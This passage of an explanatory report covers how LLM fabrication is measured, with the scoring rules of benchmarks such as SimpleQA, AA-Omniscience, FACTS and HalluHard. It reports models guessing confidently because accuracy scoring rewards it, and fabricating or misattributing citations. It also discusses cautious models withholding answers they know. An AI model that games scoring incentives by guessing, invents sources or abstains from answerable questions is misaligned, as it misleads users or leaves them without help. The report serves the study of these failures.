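A nat is the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms. For ten answers, entropy ranges from 0, when all have the same meaning, to ln 10, or about 2.30, when all have different meanings. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which here would be 0.39.

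Farquhar and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well semantic entropy separates wrong answers from right ones. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and tasks. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning averaged lower, at 0.691, because it also counts differences in phrasing.

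Some mistakes come from the clustering. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave the full date and others only the year. The method put them in separate clusters and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. Ten samples can also miss real uncertainty. If a model gives a different answer 5% of the time, all ten samples will match about 60% of the time. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that the underlying probabilities can shift when the model changes slightly, so the score is uncertain too.

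Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into separate claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. However, semantic entropy may become a weaker signal after the first fabrication. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that it was 28–34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first unsupported claim in a run. His explanation is that the model continues with confidence from its earlier fabrication as if it were true. The result comes from a single author's tests on four small models, so it needs confirmation on larger ones.

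### Errors that never vary

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. If a model recommends ibuprofen to the warfarin patient in all ten samples, the answers form one cluster and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, the same as if it had recommended paracetamol ten times. A model that recommends paracetamol in only six of the ten samples gets a higher entropy, and so looks less trustworthy than the model that is always wrong. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not help with systematic errors, such as misconceptions learned from training data.

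*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how well semantic entropy detects wrong answers that a model gives consistently. The researchers counted a wrong answer as a stable error if 15 further samples all had the same meaning. On four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 for errors that varied, but only 0.36–0.54 for stable errors. Values below 0.5 mean that the wrong answers tended to look more certain than the right ones. The definition makes this likely, because stable errors do not vary across the samples, while some right answers do.

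Tan and colleagues tested Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer of the errors that vary, but the number of stable errors stayed level or rose slightly. If the trend continues in newer models, stable errors will make up a growing share of the remaining errors, and semantic entropy will detect a smaller share of the total.

Other detectors that rely on a model's own uncertainty have a similar weakness. Ganesh and colleagues tested four of them on three benchmarks and compared the average scores across 16 models. The scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but between right and wrong answers in only 6.

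A second model can help detect stable errors, because different models often make different ones. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error. Tan and colleagues therefore passed each answer to a second model and trained a small classifier on each model's internal activations. For stable errors by Llama3.1-8B on science questions, adding the second model raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.83, even though the classifiers had been trained on trivia questions. Unlike semantic entropy, this method needs a set of answers already marked right or wrong, so it loses the main convenience of checking a model against itself.

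## How fabrication is scored in short factual answers

A short factual question has one right answer, so an evaluator can count false answers directly, including errors that a model repeats in every sample. Benchmarks of such questions usually treat every wrong answer as a fabrication, whether the model made it up or learned it from a faulty source. They differ in how they score *abstention*, declining to answer or saying that one doesn't know.

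### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Plain accuracy scoring gives 0 to both wrong answers and abstentions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this teaches models to guess. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so the expected score for a guess is about 0.003, which is more than the 0 for abstaining.

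Developers choose between models and training methods partly by benchmark scores, so how benchmarks score abstention can influence how models behave. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a grader model rates replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. "I don't know" might get only 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

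The 2026 article also compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers.

SimpleQA's designers did not intend accuracy to be its headline measure. One alternative is the F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are right:

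F = 2 × right / (all questions + right + wrong)

GPT-5-mini has a slightly higher F-score, at 23% against 21%. But a guess still raises the F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model with an F-score of 23% would gain from guessing whenever it was more than about 12% confident.

SimpleQA also has some wrong answers in its key, an uneven choice of topics and redundant questions. According to *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, part of the public test library Inspect Evals, a 1,000-question successor called SimpleQA Verified addresses these faults.

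### The threshold rule

A penalty for wrong answers can make guessing unprofitable. In the rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025, each question comes with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). If the model has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is:

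*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is zero when *p* = *t*, so answering beats abstaining only when the model's confidence is above the threshold. The table gives the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence:

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
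| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 article.)

An evaluator can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 for a right answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. At *t* = 0.75, a model gets three quarters of a mark for abstaining, so it should answer only if it has a better than 75% chance of being right.

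With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini's score on SimpleQA is 16.0 − 20.8 = −4.8 and o4-mini's is 20.6 − 76.8 = −56.2. Both scores are negative, so either model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. GPT-5-mini scores higher than o4-mini at any penalty above about 0.08.

No single threshold suits every use. For example, Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. They therefore propose an *open rubric*, in which each question states the penalty for wrong answers. When they told GPT-5-mini that there was no penalty, it abstained on only 1.5% of questions and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini was less accurate in the first test because it was more cautious, not because it knew less.

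They also tried open rubrics on four leading models in February 2026. Stating a penalty of 1 improved every model's score on a scale from −100 to 100. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 43 to 46, Claude Opus 4.5 from 7 to 14, GPT-5 from 5 to 18 and Grok 4 from 2 to 22. But when the stated penalty was 3 or 9, all four had negative scores. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but they overestimated their chances of being right and did not abstain enough. Kalai and colleagues concede that leaving the penalty unstated has one advantage, because real users rarely state one either.

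Developers can also use the rule in training. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2*t* − 1 for abstaining, which is the same rule on a different scale. In one version, the model states its confidence *p* along with its answer, and the answer counts as an abstention if *p* is below *t*. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward becomes:

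reward = *v* − (*p* − *v*)²

The score subtracts the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer therefore gets −0.81 if given with 90% confidence and −0.01 if given with 10% confidence. This squared difference is the Brier score, a standard measure of how good stated probabilities are. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) also adds a Brier score to the training reward, arguing that training on right and wrong alone often makes a model's confidence less reliable and increases its wrong answers on other kinds of problem.

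### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

An agent built on GPT-5 writes the questions from authoritative sources, and people review them. The agent rewrites or removes questions that have more than one possible answer or that depend on the wording of a source. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It also tries the questions on models from several developers to make sure the questions are difficult enough. Error rates are therefore higher than a user would see on everyday questions. Jackson and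 colleagues acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 might suit models from the same family.

The model takes the test without a search tool or documents. The prompt requests only the answer and states that saying it doesn't know is better than answering incorrectly. The prompt doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer, so this is not an open rubric, and the model has no basis for choosing whether to answer at 60% confidence or only at 90%.

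A grader model then gives each reply one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the key has 24.8. Jackson and colleagues give these examples:

- Correct: "24.8".
- Partially correct: "25", which is accurate but not detailed enough.
- Incorrect: "28.0".
- Not attempted: a reply that the model isn't certain of the value without checking a source.

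A reply that admits ignorance and then suggests two names counts as not attempted, even if one of the names is right. The boundary between correct and partially correct is less clear. Under the grading instructions, "100.2 million" is correct when the key has "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the key has 28.

If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three measures are:

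accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, so the penalty is 1 and the threshold is *t* = 0.5. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might reduce the penalty to 0.5, which would lower the threshold to one third.

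Any two of the measures determine the third. With accuracy *A* and hallucination rate *H* written as fractions, a model answers wrongly on *H*(1 − *A*) of all questions, so:

net score = 100 × [*A* − *H*(1 − *A*)]

### Results since November 2025

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates of 81% and 64% gave them net scores of about −10 and about 0 by the formula above.

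Artificial Analysis released a new version of the test in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions, each asked once. Jackson and colleagues had found that repeating the test ten times hardly changed the score. In the results in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%.

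Fable 5.1's accuracy is 22 points above its net score, so it answered 22% of the questions wrongly. It did not get full marks on 32%, so its hallucination rate is 22/32, or about 69%. Carbon's published hallucination rate is 11%, and solving the formula for accuracy gives (0.54 + 0.11)/(1 + 0.11), or about 59%. The last column of the table shows what the same answers would score with a penalty of 3. All the calculated figures are approximate because the published ones are rounded.

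| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or unattempted | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score with penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 | 2 |
| A model that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Fable 5.1 would score higher than Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half the credit for a right one. With a penalty of 3, it would score barely higher than a model that always abstains, though it might abstain more if the prompt stated that penalty.

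For a net score written as a fraction, the standard error is √((right + wrong − net²)/*n*). It is 1.5 points for Fable 5.1 and 1.1 points for Carbon, so the 8-point gap between them is too large to be chance. The 2-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 could easily be chance.

The best net score has therefore risen from 4.8 to 54 in eleven months. The only intermediate figure is from spring 2026, when a newsletter by Doroshenko listed Claude Opus 4.7 in second place with 26.17, so the best model then must have scored at least that much. The two earlier figures come from the original questions. Version 1.1 left out saturated questions, which lowered most models' scores, so the improvement on the original set would probably have been larger.

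Leaked questions could also have raised the scores, since Artificial Analysis published 10% of the original set. Models that had memorised the published questions would do better on those than on the private ones. But across 86 models, scores on version 1.1 averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions. A few models could still have seen those questions without changing the average much.

### What the hallucination rate measures

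Fable 5.1 has a hallucination rate of 69%, while the 2025 figures for Claude 4.1 Opus imply a rate of about 49% at launch. But Fable 5.1 answered only 22% of all questions wrongly, compared with 31% for Opus, even though Fable 5.1's question set was harder. Its hallucination rate is higher because it misses fewer questions and abstains on a smaller share of those it misses.

Fable 5.1's hallucination rate of 69% is calculated only from the questions it did not get fully right. It is an estimate of how often the model answers wrongly when it doesn't know the answer. Readers will probably take it for the share of the model's answers that are false, but that share is at most 22/90, or 24%.

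The blog Live in the Future made a related mistake with GPT-5.5, which it listed at 57% accuracy and an 86% hallucination rate. It divided 86 by 57 and concluded that the model gives 1.51 confident wrong answers for every right one. The 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 did not get right, so the model answered about 37% of all questions wrongly, or 0.65 wrong answers for every right one.

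The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.1 learned the answers to half of the 10% of questions on which it now abstains or is partly right. It would then get 73% of questions right and 22% wrong, and would abstain or be partly right on 5%. Its net score would rise from 46 to 51, but so would its hallucination rate, from 69% to 81%. Comparisons between models have the same problem, because each model's rate covers a different set of questions. The questions a strong model misses are likely to be harder than those a weak model misses.

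Readers may also mistake calibration error for a measure of fabrication. It measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, and Humanity's Last Exam reports it alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could give only wrong answers, state 0% confidence in each and have no calibration error. A model that answered every question correctly with 0% confidence would have the worst possible calibration error without fabricating anything.

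### The cost of abstaining too often

A model that always abstains is useless, but its hallucination rate is 0%, the best possible. Its net score of 0 would have put it fourth of the 36 models in 2025, though even the most cautious of those models attempted 42% of the questions. The best models now score around 50, so a net score of 0 is no longer competitive, but ranking models by hallucination rate alone still favours cautious ones. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%. It was not in the top three by net score, so it scored at most 46 and its accuracy was below 50%.

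An evaluator can't tell from those figures whether Argon withheld answers it knew or knew less than Carbon. To find out, the evaluator can ask the same questions again and tell the model to guess. Kalai and colleagues' results for GPT-5-mini allow a rough version of this check. When the model stopped abstaining, it attempted an extra 61.7% of the questions, but its right answers rose by only 5.8 points. Fewer than one in ten of the withheld answers would have been right, so abstaining was justified at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, but not under plain accuracy, where a wrong answer loses no points.

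Other ways of increasing abstention lose more right answers. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple consistency check, in which a model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree and abstains if they don't. On SimpleQA without a stated penalty, their results imply the following changes, in percentage points of all questions:

| Model | Wrong answers avoided | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
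| Grok 4 | 32 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 30 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 3 |

The check improved every model's net score but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would reject it. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least half the credit for a right one. For GPT-5, a penalty of about a quarter of the credit is enough.

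The net score gives every abstention 0, but the harm from an abstention depends on what the user does next. If a model tells the patient on warfarin that it doesn't know which painkiller is safer, the patient may ask a pharmacist or may take the ibuprofen already in the cupboard. AA-Omniscience also contains only difficult questions, so it can't show whether a model has become reluctant to answer easy ones. To test for that, an evaluator would need to include questions the model is known to answer correctly and count how many it declines.

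### Missing knowledge and wrong knowledge

A model may answer wrongly because it never learned the fact and guessed, or because it learned something false. The three measures in AA-Omniscience count both as the same error, although the remedies differ.

Kalai and colleagues mathematically analyse the errors that models make when they lack knowledge of arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which can't be worked out from a pattern. After a model has first been trained to predict text, its hallucination rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appeared exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appeared only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contained no errors. Models rarely make mistakes about the capitals of countries, which appear many times. The result depends on idealised assumptions and does not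 cover later training, which can teach a model to abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

Abstention helps much less when a model has learned something false. If faulty text has taught it that ibuprofen is the safer painkiller to take with warfarin, it may be 95% confident and will answer even when the confidence threshold for answering is 90%. Fixing this kind of error takes better training data or a reliable source the model can consult.

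Guesses tend to change when a question is repeated, so asking twice can roughly separate them from learned errors. The share of SimpleQA questions with a wrong answer that the model had judged consistent with its other answer was still about 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 14% for GPT-5, 15% for Grok 4 and 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. Some of these errors may reflect false beliefs, but a model can also make the same guess twice or misjudge whether its answers agree.

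Some wrong answers fit neither category. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", its answers across ten trials were 2 or 3, although the word was in the question. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same developer that reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted one D.

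## How fabrication is scored in long answers, summaries and citations

A long answer can be right on most points and made up on a few, so marking the whole text right or wrong loses most of the information. Evaluators usually split the text into claims and check each one. The score depends on how they split the text, where they look for evidence, how they score a claim when they find none, and whether a longer answer gets credit for its extra facts.

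### Claim by claim

Suppose a model tells the patient on warfarin that paracetamol is safer than ibuprofen, which hinders clotting and can make the stomach bleed, and that a 2019 trial of 1,200 patients confirmed this advice. A grader model might split the answer into four claims: paracetamol is safer, ibuprofen hinders clotting, ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed, and a 2019 trial of 1,200 patients confirmed the advice. It then looks for evidence for each claim and marks it as supported or unsupported. The trial never took place, so only three of the four claims are supported and the answer scores 75%.

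Another grader might split the last claim into three: there was a trial in 2019, it had 1,200 patients, and it confirmed the advice. The same answer would then score three out of six, or 50%. Two scores are therefore comparable only if the same method produced both lists of claims.

Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, the best-known early version, in 2023. They had models write biographies, then split each biography into short statements containing a single fact and checked the statements against Wikipedia. The score is the share of statements that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the biographies. A true statement that is missing from Wikipedia lowers the score as much as an invented one.

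The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which Wei and colleagues published in 2024 along with a set of questions called LongFact, uses Google Search instead. According to *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a model first extracts claims that make sense on their own. For each claim, it writes a search query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim. SAFE reads only the short snippets in the search results, so it may miss evidence in a table or a footnote and mark a true claim as unsupported. An ambiguous snippet can also make a false claim look supported.

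### Precision, recall and length

Evaluators call the share of claims that are supported *precision*. A model can raise its precision by writing less and keeping to the safest facts. Suppose one answer makes 10 claims, 9 of them supported, and another makes 50, 40 of them supported. The short answer has higher precision, 90% against 80%, but the long one contains more than four times as many supported claims, along with ten unsupported claims instead of one.

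To give credit for the extra facts, Wei and colleagues added a recall term. The evaluator chooses a number *K*, the number of supported facts that a reader would want. With *S* supported claims out of *n*:

precision = *S*/*n*

recall = *S*/*K*, or 1 if *S* is greater than *K*

F1@*K* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

At *K* = 40, the short answer has a recall of 9/40, or 0.225, so its F1@40 is 2 × 0.9 × 0.225/(0.9 + 0.225) = 0.36. The long answer has full recall, so its F1@40 is 2 × 0.8 × 1/(0.8 + 1), or about 0.89.

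| | Short answer (9 of 10) | Long answer (40 of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| F1@10 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| F1@20 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| F1@40 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| F1@64 | 0.24 | 0.70 |

The short answer scores higher only if *K* is 10 or less, so the evaluator's choice of *K* can decide the ranking. Recall here is also only a count of true details, so an answer with 40 minor ones about the two painkillers would have full recall at *K* = 40, even if it left out the risk of bleeding.

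Neither measure accounts for how much harm a false claim does. An evaluator could instead subtract a penalty for each unsupported claim, as AA-Omniscience does for wrong answers. If each supported claim earns one point, the short answer would score 9 minus one penalty, and the long answer 40 minus ten penalties. The short answer scores higher if the penalty is more than about 3.4 points. A penalty that large may be reasonable for medical advice but seems harsh for film trivia.

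### Scoring against a supplied document

When a model has to work from a document, the evaluator can check its answer against that document. Vectara, a company that sells search software, runs a well-known test of this kind. It asks each model to summarize each document in a set, using only the facts in that document. A classifier then scores how consistent each summary is with its document, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries it judges inconsistent.

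This rate counts summaries rather than claims, so it penalises longer summaries. If each claim has a 2% chance of being unsupported and the errors are independent, a summary with 5 claims has about a 10% chance of containing at least one error, and a summary with 20 claims has about a 33% chance. Two models that are equally reliable on each claim can therefore have very different hallucination rates. A model could also get a perfect score by copying a sentence or two from each document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more demanding test, which requires long responses that stay within a supplied document and also do what the user asked.

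*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) combines this test with three others. Grounding tests answers from a supplied document, Parametric tests answers from memory, Search gives the model a search tool, and Multimodal asks about images. The data-science platform Kaggle runs the models and keeps some of the prompts private, to make it harder for developers to tune a model to the test. The overall FACTS Score is the average accuracy on the four tests. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these results for three models from 2025 (the averages for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are calculated from the other columns):

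| Model | Grounding | Parametric | Search | Multimodal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 46.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% | 39.2% | 51.3% |

The three models score within 8 points of each other on Grounding, but Gemini 3 Pro leads Claude Opus 4.5 by 46 points on Parametric. Grounding tests whether a model can find the relevant passage in a document it is given and restate it without adding anything. On Parametric there is no document, so the model needs to have learned the fact in training and to recognise when it hasn't. Because these are different abilities, a low hallucination rate on summaries is weak evidence that a model's answers from memory are reliable.

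Hacks/Hackers concludes from the average that the best model gets facts wrong about a third of the time. This probably overstates the error rate, since abstentions also count as failures in the accuracy score.

Fan and colleagues object more fundamentally that tests with a supplied document partly measure how well a model follows instructions, because the model has to ignore everything else it knows. *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models*, a ranking from the University of Hong Kong's business school, openly combines faithfulness to the input and instruction-following in one score, which also covers formatting errors. It scores factual errors separately. GPT-5 in its thinking mode scored 72 for facts and a perfect 100 for following the input and instructions. Its final score of 86 is the average of the two, so a reader who saw only that number would miss the model's weakness on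 facts.

### HalluHard: does the source exist, and does it support the claim?

Many requests come with no document, so the model has to find or remember its own sources. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test how accurately models do this. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from obscure papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half from papers with more than 1,000. The papers and guidelines all date from 2023 or earlier, so the models could have seen them in training.

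Each conversation has three turns. The model answers the opening question, and another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far. Every question comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

A grader model then extracts claims that have a citation attached. For each claim, it runs up to five rounds of web searches, stopping when it has enough evidence, and can open web pages and PDFs to read more than a snippet. It asks whether the cited source exists and matches the details given (*reference grounding*), and whether the source supports the claim (*content grounding*). A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check:

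hallucination rate = hallucinated claims / extracted claims that the grader could verify

One of the paper's examples describes SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge" and cites the paper that introduced it. The cited paper exists, but it requires every question to have an answer that does not change over time. Looking up only the title would not reveal the error.

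Programming answers rarely have citations, so the grader looks instead for packages, functions or installation commands that don't exist. If a response contains even one invented function, the whole response counts as a hallucination. The average across the four domains therefore combines a rate per claim with a rate per response.

To save money, Fan and colleagues used only 100 opening questions in each of the other three domains and took five claims at random from each response. All of the models they tested date from 2025. These are the hallucination rates for some of the leading ones:

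| Domain | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking with search | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% | 46.0% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.1% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.9% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% | 31.7% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% | 61.9% |

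A rate of 30% from 1,500 claims would have a standard error of 1.2 points if the claims were independent, but claims from the same conversation are not. At the extreme, if the 15 claims in each of the 100 conversations were either all right or all wrong, the standard error would be 4.6 points. The effects of search on research and medical questions are much larger than that. The small increases for Claude Opus 4.5 on programming and for GPT-5.2 on legal cases could be due to chance.

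On research questions, search cut Claude Opus 4.5's reference failures from 38.6% to 7.0% and its content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. These percentages overlap, because a claim whose source doesn't exist normally fails on content too. Subtracting the reference failures from the overall hallucination rate leaves the claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them:

| Model (research questions) | Source failed the check | Real source, unsupported claim | Passed both checks |
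|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

With search, GPT-5.2 rarely cited a paper that didn't exist, but it attached unsupported claims to real papers almost as often as it did without search. Readers may find these errors harder to catch than invented papers, because the link works and the title looks right. Search halved these errors for Claude Opus 4.5, but about a quarter of its claims that cited a real source were still unsupported.

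Fan and colleagues suggest that titles are easier to get right because they appear in many places online, while the details of a paper often appear only in its full text. Search doesn't always help with those details, because many papers are PDFs that the models could not open from the search results. The choice of sources may also explain part of the difference between the two models. Claude's claims may have been easier to support because it cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT cited research papers more often.

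In the three domains with citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns. A model's earlier answers are part of its input for the next one, and Fan and colleagues argue that mistakes in them lead to more mistakes. Of the incorrect references from the first turn, 34 of GPT-5.2's 166 reappeared later, but only 10 of Claude Opus 4.5's 256, so repeated references can't fully explain the rise for Claude Opus 4.5. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, since they tend to ask for more detail. In programming, the rate fell in later turns as conversations moved from building something new to fixing a particular function.

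Letting a model reason for longer had mixed effects. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level, while the number of different sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073. Fan and colleagues note that longer, more detailed answers create more opportunities to hallucinate. At the same hallucination rate per claim, a longer answer contains more false claims. The rate itself rises only if the extra claims are less reliable than the others.

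HalluHard also argues that taking five claims from every response keeps the comparison fair between models that write a lot and models that write little. This stops long answers from dominating the total, but it doesn't add a recall term. Five random claims from the short answer in the earlier example would still have an expected precision of 90%, and five from the long one would have 80%. A model that made only a few safe claims would still score well.

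In a smaller experiment on when models guess instead of abstaining, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about invented things, such as a mountain called Everbriar, and others about obscure real details, such as the dimensions of a painting shown in a local gallery. The models abstained more often on the invented items. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where an obscure painting leaves a few traces, enough to prompt a guess, while an invented mountain leaves none.

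### Verifier mistakes and missing evidence

To check their grader, Fan and colleagues asked two postgraduate students to mark more than 120 claims from ten responses to research questions. This took about ten hours, because the students had to understand the papers before they could judge the claims. The table shows how often each automatic grader agreed with the students' consensus, and how often the students agreed with each other:

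| Comparison | Source exists | Source supports claim |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's grader | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

With so few claims, the grader's 3-point lead over the OpenAI model on content could easily be chance, but the grader cost about a third as much to run. In a separate check of 100 legal claims, a person agreed with the grader 94% of the time on references and 86% of the time on content.

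Agreement of 88% leaves a lot of room for error in the final score. If the grader misjudges 12% of claims, a measured hallucination rate of 30% could correspond to a true rate between 18% and 42%, depending on the mix of false alarms and missed hallucinations. Correcting the rate would take separate figures for the grader's sensitivity and specificity, which overall agreement does not provide.

Many of the grader's mistakes came from applying the rules too strictly. It rejected a reference to a physics article because the citation gave the pages as 637–644 but the article ran to page 645. It rejected a claim about a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck because the model had added sample questions for a physics teacher that were not in the book. OpenAI's model accepted the same claim, treating the questions as illustrations of her advice. In similar cases, one student wanted the source's own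 terms while the other accepted a paraphrase.

The grader could also be too lenient. It accepted a broad rule about puns in trademarks, supposedly from a case about the name "Fish-Fri", although the court's opinion did not state the rule in that form.

Other mistakes come from missing evidence. In about half of the cases where HalluHard's grader judged content correctly and SAFE did not, SAFE had retrieved too little of the source. For example, SAFE rejected a claim about a review of particle physics because the snippets didn't mention the effect, although the full text discussed it explicitly. HalluHard's grader had a similar problem with court records. It found an appeals court case but could not confirm the volume and page numbers, so it marked a correct citation as a failure.

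Evaluators also have to decide how to treat sources they can't open. Suppose a model makes 100 claims, of which 60 are supported, 20 are unsupported and 20 cite pages that are temporarily unavailable. The hallucination rate is 25% if the evaluator leaves out those last 20 claims, 40% if they are counted as unsupported and 20% if they are counted as supported. HalluHard leaves out claims that its grader can't verify for technical reasons, but counts a source that the grader can't find at all as a hallucination. Fan and colleagues didn't publish results for Gemini with search because their grader couldn't open the links that Gemini's search tool returned.

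HalluHard also leaves out claims without a citation. A model that ignored the instruction and cited sources only for its safest claims would get a lower hallucination rate, even if the rest of its answer was made up.

When a model has a hallucination rate of 84%, some of the claims counted as hallucinations may be true. For legal cases, the grader's instructions require every part of a claim to have support and every detail of the citation to match, so a true claim with the wrong year in its citation fails. The rate also depends heavily on the topics chosen. Fan and colleagues report that, even without search, the GPT-5 family's hallucination rate is down to about 1% on LongFact, whose topics are well covered online. On HalluHard's medical questions, GPT-5 had a rate of 92.8%.

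### When one fabrication fails the whole document

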